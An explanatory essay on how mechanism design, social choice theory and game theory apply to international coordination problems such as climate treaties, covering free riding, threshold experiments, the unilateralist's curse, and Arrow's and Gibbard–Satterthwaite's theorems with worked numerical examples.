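# Institutional design for collective decisions under global coordination failure: what mechanism design and social choice theory offer

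## Collective decisions without a world government: the basic ideas

A collective decision is one that several parties make together and that affects all of them. Within a country, parliaments make such decisions, tax offices collect the money for them, and courts enforce them. Countries have no comparable institutions above them, yet the climate, the ozone layer and the tuna of the open ocean depend on what all countries do. Often each country does less than it would like all countries, itself included, to do. Coordination failure is the broad name for such outcomes, in which all the parties could have been better off but each had reasons not to act alone.

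Three bodies of theory apply to this problem. Social choice theory is about turning the preferences of many people into one decision, as a voting rule does. Mechanism design is about choosing rules that lead self-interested people to the outcome the rule-maker wants, even when they know things the rule-maker does not. Institutional economics is about the rules that groups follow in practice and the resources needed to make, monitor and enforce them.

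### A small game between countries

Game theory supplies the common vocabulary. A *game* is any situation in which what each player gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. For example, two countries deciding whether to clean up a shared river are playing a game. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values the result, so a clean river might have a payoff of 5 for the country downstream and 1 for the country upstream. Leonid Hurwicz, the economist who founded mechanism design, distinguished payoffs from outcomes. His Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), uses the example of an election, where the outcome is the person who wins and the payoff is how a given voter feels about it.

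Economists who study climate treaties have a standard small model, which Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, use in the following form. There are N identical countries. Each chooses its abatement q, the amount by which it cuts its emissions, and country i receives

payoff of country i = b × (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) − ½ × c × qᵢ²

Here b is the value to one country of one unit of abatement in any country, and c sets how fast a country's cost rises as it abates more. The cost term counts only the country's own abatement, while the benefit term counts everybody's because a stable climate is a *non-excludable public good*, a benefit that nobody can withhold from those who did not contribute to it. A country that keeps burning coal gets the same milder summers as a neighbour that closed its coal power stations.

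Suppose each country considers only its own benefits and costs. One more unit of abatement brings it b and costs it c × q, so it abates until the two are equal, at q = b/c. A unit is worth b to the country however much the others abate, so b/c is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best whatever the others choose. When every country chooses b/c, the result is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. A Nash equilibrium need not involve dominant strategies. If all drivers keep right, they are in a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by switching to the left alone, but keeping right is not a dominant strategy because keeping left would be best if everyone else did.

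Suppose the countries choose together and maximise the sum of their payoffs. A unit of abatement is worth b to each of N countries, or N × b in total, so each country should abate until the cost of another unit, c × q, equals N × b. This gives q = N × b/c. This outcome is *efficient*, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The outcome at q = b/c is not efficient, because all N countries would gain by moving to q = N × b/c. Where the parties can pay one another, the efficient outcome is the one with the largest total net benefit.

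With ten countries and b = c = 1, each country acting alone abates 1 unit, so total abatement is 10 and each gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. At the joint optimum each abates 10, so the total is 100 and each gets 100 − 50 = 50. The economist Scott Barrett used the same model in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture organisation. He set b = 10 and c = 0.25, which multiplies both payoffs by 400, to 3,800 and 20,000.

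The report also gives a formula for the world's total loss when cooperation fails, b² × N × (N − 1)² / 2c, which comes to 405 in the example with payoffs of 9.5 and 50. The loss is large when abatement is valuable and cheap. When b is small and c is large, the countries would do little even if they cooperated fully, so the world loses little from a weak treaty.

The model covers only one period, but real governments deal with each other repeatedly. How much this helps them cooperate depends on their *discount factor*, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on the next period relative to this one. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 treats a payoff of 50 next year as worth 45 now. The higher the discount factor, the more a government has to fear from retaliation. The model also assumes that every ton abated brings the same benefit. If each extra ton of pollution instead does more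 harm the more pollution there already is, then, as Barrett (2000) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, a state does best to abate less when others abate more. It then no longer has a dominant strategy, though it is still tempted to leave the work to others.

### Rules for people who know more than the rule-maker

Everyone in the model knows b and c. In practice, each party has a *type*, its private knowledge of its own costs and benefits. A government may know that it would lose the next election if it closed its coal mines, for instance, while its treaty partners can only guess. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that specify what each participant may report or do and what outcome and payments follow. For example, an authority might ask each of several towns how much it values cleaner air, then use a published formula to set every town's pollution cut and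 payment.

It may seem odd that rules can lead to the right outcome when the person who wrote them does not know what the right outcome is. Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize with Hurwicz and Roger Myerson, has a small example of how this works. In Maskin (2007), *Mechanism Design*, an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. There are two possible states of the world, and Alice and Bob know which one holds while the authority does not. Their rankings, best first, are these:

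| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that Alice and Bob both rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose it asks them which state holds and tosses a coin when they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always answers "state 1", and the authority tosses the coin every time. Economists call a mechanism *incentive compatible* when each participant does best by reporting its type truthfully. Asking Alice and Bob directly is not incentive compatible.

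Maskin's solution lets Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right give coal, Bottom and Left give nuclear power, and Bottom and Right give gas. In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does. Alice expects Left and prefers oil to nuclear power, so she chooses Top and they get oil. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does. Bob prefers gas to nuclear power, so he chooses Right and they get gas. The authority achieves its goal in both states without having to know which one holds.

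The trick works only if Alice and Bob take part and the authority delivers the fuel that the table prescribes, both of which the example assumes.

### What is different between states

Within a country, a government can handle both. Baliga and Maskin (2002) show in *Mechanism Design for the Environment* that communities that pollute one another's air will not reach an efficient agreement by negotiating, since each does better by letting the others negotiate and pay. They conclude that the government "or some other coercive authority" has to impose a mechanism. States have no such authority above them, and three facts follow from that or make it worse.

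No one can force a state to join a treaty, and a state may do better by staying out. In the ten-country example, suppose nine countries sign and each abates 9 units, the level that is best for the nine together. The tenth country abates 1 unit and gets 82 − 0.5 = 81.5, against the 50 it would get as a member. Members can also leave easily, since the Paris Agreement and the United Nations climate convention both let a party withdraw by written notice, which takes effect a year later. The United States has given notice under both. It left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations notification *United States of America: Withdrawal* (2025), and its exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second United Nations notification (2026).

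Most other countries have stayed in the Paris agreement. *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement for second time* (The Independent, 2026) lists only Iran, Libya and Yemen alongside the United States as non-parties. But wide membership is weak evidence of cooperation when each country sets its own target, as in Paris. In the FAO report, Barrett had already raised this doubt about the climate and biodiversity conventions that some 150 countries signed around 1992, noting that they might achieve the joint optimum or might only write down what each country would have done anyway.

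No outside body enforces the treaties that states sign. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* makes every treaty in force binding on its parties, but it does not provide for enforcement. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but it cannot force the offender to appear and defend itself or to bear a punishment that the court imposes. In the example, a country that signs for 10 units and quietly does only 1, while the other nine keep their word, gets 91 − 0.5 = 90.5. A treaty therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party keeps it out of its own interest, and in this model no treaty of more than three countries is self-enforcing.

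Hurwicz argued that a Nash equilibrium does not enforce itself. By definition, nobody gains by departing from it, but the definition compares only the moves that the rules allow. A player may also have illegal moves, such as filing false emissions figures. The players are always in the larger game that includes these moves, so some kind of enforcement is needed to make them less attractive than the legal ones.

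States comply with treaties more often than this reasoning might suggest. Barrett's 2000 article calls their record exemplary, and gives as one possible reason the custom of keeping treaties, backed by the damage that a breach does to a state's reputation. But states choose which treaties to sign, so their good record is weak evidence of how they would behave under a demanding one. Barrett cites the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries, as a case where negotiators worked hard on targets and timetables but neglected participation and enforcement.

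Each state also knows its own costs better than others do. In *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013) mainly have political costs in mind. Engineers and economists can estimate from published data what it costs a country to change its power stations, but they have much less evidence of what the change would cost its government politically. A country that has joined an agreement can therefore act as though its costs were higher than they are and leave more of the work to the other members.

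### Three jobs for an institution

Suppose countries meet to set a limit on a pollutant. They want different limits but must settle on one. To divide the cuts sensibly, they need to learn what the cuts would cost each country. Afterward, the countries have to ratify the result and carry it out. So an institution has to combine preferences into a decision, draw out private information, and get parties to join and comply.

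Social choice theory studies which rule to use for combining participants' preferences. In its basic form, it assumes that their rankings are known and that the decision is binding. Mechanism design deals with private information and does not assume that people report it honestly. Much of the earlier work in mechanism design still assumed full participation, however, and Saijo and Yamato objected that it implicitly required every agent to take part in whatever mechanism the designer provided. The theory of self-enforcing agreements, which includes Barrett's treaty model, studies whether participants will join and comply. Institutional economics also studies these problems and adds evidence on how groups monitor and punish their own members.

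The jobs conflict, so an institution that does well on information can do badly on participation. In Martimort and Sand-Zantman's optimal agreement, countries with high abatement costs pay into a fund that subsidises abatement in low-cost countries. A bigger fund draws more effort from the low-cost countries but gives the high-cost countries more reason to stay out, so the agreement has to stop short of the efficient level of effort.

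### Where the theories came from, and who the designer is

Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) founded modern social choice theory by proving that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets all of a short list of mild conditions. Mechanism design grew out of an argument over central planning. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planned economy could do as well as a market, and Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. Maskin recalls that Hurwicz found the dispute frustrating because neither side had defined words such as "decentralization". Hurwicz set out to define them. According to *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007), his 1960 paper was the first to describe a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to each set of messages.

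In *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) drew on large field studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world to challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them. In laboratory experiments, letting participants talk also reduced overuse of a shared resource, contrary to what standard game theory predicts. These findings are encouraging for states, which also have to manage without a ruler, but the parallel is loose because farmers on one canal are few and see one another often. Barrett gives those same two conditions as reasons why regional problems are easier for countries to solve than global ones.

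The designer of the rules is often someone with authority, but the parties can also design the rules themselves. In Maskin's lecture, the government designs a public works scheme, the seller usually designs an auction, and the framers of the constitution design an electoral system. But in his example of a home buyer and a builder who negotiate a contract, the two parties are the designers. A treaty is like the building contract, because the states that negotiate it design its rules, but it has no court to enforce it.

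When parties write their own rules, each considers how those rules will affect it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that an efficient institution may not be chosen, because whoever has the power to choose will act in their own interests. The parties must also police themselves, which raises the problem in Hurwicz's title of who guards the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Hurwicz proposed a circle instead: guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Treaty members who inspect one another form such a circle. It works if each member can see what its neighbour is doing and finds it worthwhile to act on what it sees.

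## Kinds of coordination failure and what each one calls for

How much enforcement a treaty needs depends on what each member would gain by breaking it. In the climate model, every country gains by leaving part of its work to the others. Many other problems between states have a different structure, and some are much easier to solve.

### Two games that are easy to confuse

In the climate model with only two countries, A and B, and b = c = 1, each country abates 1 unit if it acts alone and 2 units at the joint optimum. Suppose the climate also has a tipping point, which the countries will cross unless they abate 4 units between them. Crossing it causes a jump in damage that lowers each country's payoff by 1. The table gives A's payoff and then B's, without and with the tipping point.

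| | No tipping point, B abates 2 | No tipping point, B abates 1 | Tipping point, B abates 2 | Tipping point, B abates 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A abates 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 2.5 | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| A abates 1 | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Without the tipping point, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each gains by defecting (abating 1) whatever the other does, but both get less when both defect than when both cooperate (abate 2). If B abates 2, A gets 2.5 by abating 1 and only 2 by abating 2. If B abates 1, A gets 1.5 by abating 1 and only 1 by abating 2.

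With the tipping point, the countries are in an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who need one another to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Each player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. A's payoff is 2 if it matches B's 2 units of abatement and 1.5 if it abates less, so it has no reason to cheat a partner it trusts. Both countries abating 2 is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both abating 1, and mistrust alone can keep them there. With these numbers, A should abate 2 if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so.

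Credible information can solve an assurance game without changing the payoffs. A's promise to abate may not be credible, because A gains from B's abatement even if A plans to hold back (1.5 against 0.5), so A would make the promise either way. But if A visibly closes its coal power stations first, B's best reply is to abate 2 as well. Promises that bind only if others act, covered in a later section, give the same assurance without anyone having to go first.

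In the prisoner's dilemma, B would answer A's first move by abating 1. A cannot change this by talking to B, since B gains 0.5 by defecting even when B is certain that A will cooperate. The payoffs have to change, for instance by penalising a country that abates only 1 by more than 0.5. For a prisoner's dilemma played once, Barrett (1999) calls decentralisation "fatal to the collective good". States can do better only if the other members impose the penalty, for example by retaliating in later years.

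### How separate efforts combine

The climate model adds up everyone's abatement, but public goods need not work that way. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares the usual sum with two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides, and under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest. A fourth possibility is a threshold rule, under which the benefit arrives only when the sum reaches a certain level. If three countries provide 2, 5 and 8 units, everyone gets 15 under the sum rule, 2 under weakest-link and 8 under best-shot, while under the threshold rule the benefit arrives only if the threshold is 15 or lower.

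| Rule | Result | If the country at 2 adds a unit | If the country at 8 adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold of 16 | missed | reached | reached |

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global public goods in a similar way. Climate change mitigation depends on the sum of countries' efforts, because a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Without a threshold, this makes mitigation a prisoner's dilemma.

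Disease eradication follows the weakest-link rule. Countries could safely stop vaccinating against smallpox only once health workers had stopped the virus everywhere, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. A country gains nothing by running a better programme than the weakest one, but it has good reason to match the others if they all do their part, so the problem resembles an assurance game. Other countries also have a reason to fund the weakest programme, because that is where more money helps. But Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that when each participant alone knows its own costs, such a game has several equilibria, and even the best of them is inefficient.

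Asteroid deflection, one of Barrett's cases in the Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), follows the best-shot rule. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, and no other country needed to do the same. In the laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts. But free riding does little harm if one country values the good at more than its whole cost and provides it. If no country does, countries have to agree on how to share the cost.

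The polar ice sheets may follow the threshold rule. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) cites evidence that the ice sheets tipped in the past at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. Today's concentration is above 420.

Barrett's book describes two further classes, coordination on standards and mutual restraint. Countries gain by using the same standard as one another, as with international time, so they mostly need to agree on which one. Mutual restraint covers things that states ought not to do, and a single state can be enough to spoil the result.

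### When one actor is enough to cause harm

Suppose that any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Each wants what is best for the world and independently studies the harms and benefits. Even if the plan is harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one country wrongly concludes that it is beneficial. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

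In their model, each judge's estimate equals the true value of the plan plus a random error. If p is the chance that one judge mistakes a harmful plan for a good one, the chance that at least one of N independent judges does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a plan's true value is −1 and each judge's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each judge has about a 16% chance of an error above 1, which would lead it to act wrongly. The chance that at least one judge does so is 29% with two judges, 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty, even though none is selfish or biased. As the number of judges grows, the average of their estimates tends to get closer to the true value, but whether the plan goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which tends to move further above it.

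The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Twenty governments that rely on the same few climate models would tend to be wrong together, so the chance of a wrong release would be closer to the 16% for a single judge.

Bostrom and his co-authors cite the real case of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same before him. The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a good plan. With the same numbers, five countries that each hold a veto would block a plan worth +1 in 58% of cases, even though all five want the best for the world.

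The judges could share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, but they may not know who the others are, they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as with a recipe for a pathogen. Judges who cannot talk can correct for the curse privately. Each asks what the plan would be worth if its own estimate were the highest of all, just as a careful bidder at an auction considers that the winner has probably overestimated the prize. If the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two judges and above 1 when there are four. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* emphasizes that agents who understand the situation can make this kind of correction. However, they need to know roughly how many others could act and how large the errors are, and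 few governments would know this.

Judges can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group. If five judges with the numbers above take a majority vote, a harmful plan passes only when at least three are wrong. The chance of that is about 3%, compared with 58% when each acts alone. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

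This remedy is weaker between states. If each state defers only to its own national law, the plan goes ahead in whichever country has the most favourable view of it. Deciding who should vote is also difficult, because the countries able to release the particles are only a few of those that would feel the effects. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a vote among five countries able to release them, one of which intends to go ahead whatever the result. They doubt that the other four should let it vote.

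They also concede that history may not favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. Most of those with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, and many people are now glad that Daniel Ellsberg did. Their reply to such cases is that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that past societies may have held individuals back so strongly that the curse partly made up for it. Neither point settles how much conformity is right today. The case for conformity is strongest where a mistake would affect everyone and nobody could undo it.

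### Experiments with thresholds

A threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and researchers have tested whether people then cooperate. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which each member of a six-person group received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, and the group had to collect €120 by the end, or €20 a head. Players kept whatever they had left if the group reached the target. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

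In a successful group, a player who pays a fair share keeps €20. In a group where nobody pays anything, a player can expect €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Only the groups facing a 90% risk therefore had a clear common interest in reaching the target, and only about half of them reached it.

Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, repeated the 90% version in pounds with 30 groups of students, most of which reached the target. In 60 more groups, every member also lost money whenever the group was behind schedule in round 2, 4, 6 or 8. The loss was £1 each time in half of these groups and rose from £1 to £16 in the other half. These added losses did not make groups more likely to reach the final target. The make-up of the group mattered more. About a third of the players paid less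 than their £20 share, and they tended to start low and stay low. The others usually covered the gap, because this still left them with more money than failure would, but they could rarely do so when four or five of the six players underpaid.

The Max Planck Society's public summary, *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), describes such players as people who "cannot be disciplined", which is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. Losses in the experiment fell on everyone in the group alike, and no player could punish another. The experiment is good evidence that damage from climate disasters will not by itself make free riders cooperate, but it did not test penalties aimed at them.

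In all these games, the players knew exactly where the threshold was. In an experiment published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg had found that cooperation collapsed when players did not know its location, but that uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made no difference. For the 2014 paper, they tested how much uncertainty about the location it takes for cooperation to collapse. Five hundred students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute ten chips that cost €0.10 apiece and ten that cost €1, and each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15.

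Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range, and the others contribute enough to reach the top of it if you do your part. Withholding one expensive chip saves you €0.95 but raises the chance of a €15 loss from catastrophe by 1 divided by the width of the range. If the range is 10 chips wide, the added risk costs you €1.50 on average, so you contribute. If it is 20 chips wide, the added risk costs only €0.75, so you keep the chip. The players are in an assurance game when the range is narrower than 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips, and in a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

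| Threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain, the other 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 for certain, 1 with a chance of 7% | 18% |

The results changed sharply where the theory predicted. The pledges were not binding in any of the games, yet players mostly kept them when they had a reason to and broke them otherwise.

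Narrowing the range through better science might therefore help. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* with 750 people in groups of five, giving each person 40 tokens. Every group reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, and 80% collected 100 when the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150, so uncertainty reduced success less than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Only 64% of groups reached a known threshold of 150, and 28% collected 150 when the range was 100 to 200.

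Groups may have failed at the threshold of 150 because contributing required more confidence in the other players than it did at 100. Players in groups that missed the threshold lost 90% of what they had left. At 150, a player who gave a fair share of 30 tokens kept 10 if the group succeeded and 1 if it failed, while one who gave nothing to a failing group kept 4. Contributing was worthwhile only if the player thought the chance of success was at least one-third. At 100, the same calculation gives one-ninth.

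Some groups got a warning halfway through that the threshold was nearer 150 than 100. They then gave more, but only 28% of groups with a rough warning and 36% of groups with a precise one reached 150. The team's previous experiment, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), tested warnings that did not change the expected threshold. Warnings accurate to within 10% raised cooperation, but those accurate to within 30% did not.

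Rich countries may also be able to protect only themselves, an option these games leave out. In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026), 7,504 people played in groups of two rich and two poor players. The group could protect everybody for 160 units, or each player could buy protection for themselves alone for 60. Rich players bought their own protection almost twice as often as poor players, who often ended up with none.

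All these experiments involved individuals playing for small sums, and governments differ from them in many ways. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, a review of research using these games, points out that they usually start from a neutral point, with no earlier cooperation or communication between the players. The experiments are better evidence of which rule changes matter than of how often countries will succeed.

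### When the parties disagree about the game

Barrett and Dannenberg's players all knew the range of the threshold, but governments may disagree about the range and about how much damage crossing the threshold would do. In the two-country example, suppose A puts the damage from crossing the tipping point at 1 and B puts it at 0.2. A is willing to abate 2 if B does. B thinks it would get 2.3 by abating 1 and 2 by matching A, so it abates 1, and A, expecting this, does the same. Reassurance from A would not help, because B would abate 1 even if it trusted A to abate 2. B needs either better evidence of the damage or a penalty, and it may see a penalty as bullying over a danger it considers small. Rival developers of advanced AI, covered in a later section, can disagree in the same way about how dangerous their race is.

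The same difficulty affects the unilateralist's curse because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, an actor must first recognize that it is in such a situation. A government that thinks it alone can act has no reason to doubt its own estimate. It is also hard to tell honest disagreement from feigned disagreement. B may fully believe that the tipping point would cost it 1 and still claim 0.2 if it expects A to pay for B's abatement.

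## Turning many rankings into one decision: Arrow's theorem and strategic voting

States can fail to settle on a policy even when they know one another's views exactly and would all abide by a vote. Suppose three blocs with equal votes, the islands, the sellers and the exporters, must choose between a common carbon price, tradable national emission quotas, and no agreement. The islands want strong action and think a price is easier to check than quotas. The sellers are poorer countries that emit little. They like quotas because they would have spare permits to sell, whereas a price would bring them costs without that income. The exporters live off oil and want no agreement, but they would rather charge a carbon price and keep the revenue than buy permits from the sellers.

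| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | price | quotas | no agreement |
| Sellers | quotas | no agreement | price |
| Exporters | no agreement | price | quotas |

Two of the three blocs prefer the price to quotas, two prefer quotas to no agreement, and two prefer no agreement to the price. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Each bloc ranks the options consistently, but majority voting does not produce a consistent ranking, so whichever option is chosen, two of the three blocs would prefer another.

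Assemblies often vote on two options at a time, with the winner facing the next one. If the chair starts with the price against quotas, the price wins but then loses to "no agreement". If the chair starts with quotas against "no agreement", the price is the final winner. Starting with "no agreement" against the price makes quotas the final winner. A chair who favours the exporters would therefore save "no agreement" for the final vote.

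The blocs may anticipate this. If the first vote is between the price and quotas, the islands know that the price would then lose to no agreement, which they like least. They do better to vote for quotas, which then win both rounds. But even if every bloc looks ahead in this way, the three orders of voting still lead to three different results, so the chair can still get the result it wants by picking a different order.

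### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that no *social choice rule*, meaning a rule that turns the participants' preferences into a collective ranking or decision, can meet all five of the conditions below when there are three or more options. Replacing majority voting with another rule would therefore still leave at least one condition unmet. The table, which draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), lists each condition with a rule that breaks it but meets the other four.

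| Condition | In plain words | A rule that breaks only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings the parties hold | Majority voting by an odd number of parties whose rankings fit on one line |
| Ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | A ranking fixed in advance |
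| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each party ranks those two | The Borda count, which gives points for each place |
| No dictator | No single party gets its way on every pair of options, whatever the others want | One party's ranking |

With three blocs, the proof is short enough to do by hand. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) proves the theorem by listing every possible rule, and the following argument is a condensed version.

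Under independence, the result for two options can depend only on which blocs prefer which. If all three blocs agree, weak Pareto settles it. Otherwise one bloc opposes the other two, and the result depends on whether that bloc wins alone. A bloc that wins alone on one pair of options must win alone on every pair. Suppose the islands win alone on the price against quotas. Suppose also that they rank the price first, quotas second and no agreement third, while the others rank quotas first, no agreement second and the price third. The group then ranks the price above quotas, because the islands win alone, and quotas above no agreement, because everyone does. It must therefore rank the price above no agreement, so the islands win alone on that pair too. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

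That leaves three yes-or-no answers and eight possible rules. If no bloc wins alone, the rule is majority voting, which can cycle. If exactly one bloc wins alone, it also wins whenever it has a partner, because the bloc opposing them stands alone and loses. It is a dictator. If two or more blocs win alone, say the sellers and the exporters, the following rankings cause trouble:

- Islands: no agreement, quotas, price
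- Sellers: quotas, no agreement, price
- Exporters: no agreement, price, quotas

Only the exporters prefer the price to quotas, and only the sellers prefer quotas to no agreement, but each group gets its way. Everyone prefers no agreement to the price, so the collective ranking is again a cycle. That leaves only the three dictatorships.

D'Antoni counts more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways of turning three parties' rankings of three options into one ranking. Independence and weak Pareto cut that number to eight. With six parties, the same conditions leave more than two billion rules, but D'Antoni gives a procedure that finds, for each rule that is not a dictatorship, a set of rankings that makes it produce a cycle. The proof covers parties who are never indifferent between two options. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend the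 link between Arrow's theorem and cycles to parties who sometimes are.

### Gaining by misreporting

Most familiar voting methods give up independence. Under the Borda count with four options, each voter's ranking gives 4 points to the option in first place, 3 to the next, then 2 and 1. Suppose that at a later meeting all three blocs want an agreement, and the options now include a joint research fund. The islands rank the price first, then quotas, the fund and no agreement. The sellers and the exporters both rank quotas first, then the price, the fund and no agreement. Quotas get 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points and the price gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so quotas win.

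The islands can do better by lying. If they report quotas as their last choice, quotas fall to 9 points and the price wins with 10. The result has flipped even though no bloc has reversed its ranking of the price against quotas, which independence forbids. The other two blocs might retaliate by putting the price last. Quotas would then tie with the research fund at 9 points each, although the fund is really every bloc's third choice. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he meant his scheme for honest people.

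A rule is *strategy-proof* if each participant does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a rule cannot be strategy-proof if it picks a single winner for every set of rankings, allows at least three options to win, and has no dictator. So no cleverer points system could remove the Borda count's vulnerability to strategic voting.

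Gibbard's proof relied on Arrow's theorem. In outline, a strategy-proof rule can be used to rank any two options by moving both to the top of every party's list, without changing which of the two each party prefers, and seeing which one wins. How the parties arrange the options lower down cannot affect this winner, because otherwise some party could gain by rearranging them. Doing this for every pair therefore produces a collective ranking that satisfies independence. The ranking also satisfies Arrow's other conditions except non-dictatorship, so it must have a dictator, who also dictates the winner under the original rule. Reny (2001) later proved Arrow's theorem and a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem side by side with the same argument.

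Maskin's scheme for Alice and Bob avoids this result because it requires only a Nash equilibrium, not dominant strategies. Alice and Bob can find the equilibrium because they know each other's rankings.

### Can unanimous preference override a right?

Some choices seem to belong to one party alone, however the others would vote. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that if even two parties each have the final say over one pair of options, no rule that accepts all rankings can both respect unanimous preferences and avoid cycles.

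Sen's example has two men, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads the book, Lewd reads it and Prude does not, though both would rather Prude had read it instead.

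States can be in the same position. Suppose country A would most like its neighbour B to build a nuclear reactor, since this would replace coal plants whose smoke drifts into A. Next best for A is to build one itself, and worst is no reactor. B distrusts nuclear power and would most like no reactor, but it would rather have one at home, where its own inspectors can run the checks, than in A. If each country decides what happens on its own soil, B doesn't build and A does, although both would prefer a reactor in B.

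The two states could try to resolve the conflict by trading their rights in a treaty, with B agreeing to build and A agreeing not to. Lewd and Prude could make a similar trade in a contract that a court would enforce. Without similar enforcement, B would gain by cancelling its reactor once A had cancelled, because B would rather have no reactor at all than build its own. Sen's conflict is therefore harder to bargain away between states than between citizens.

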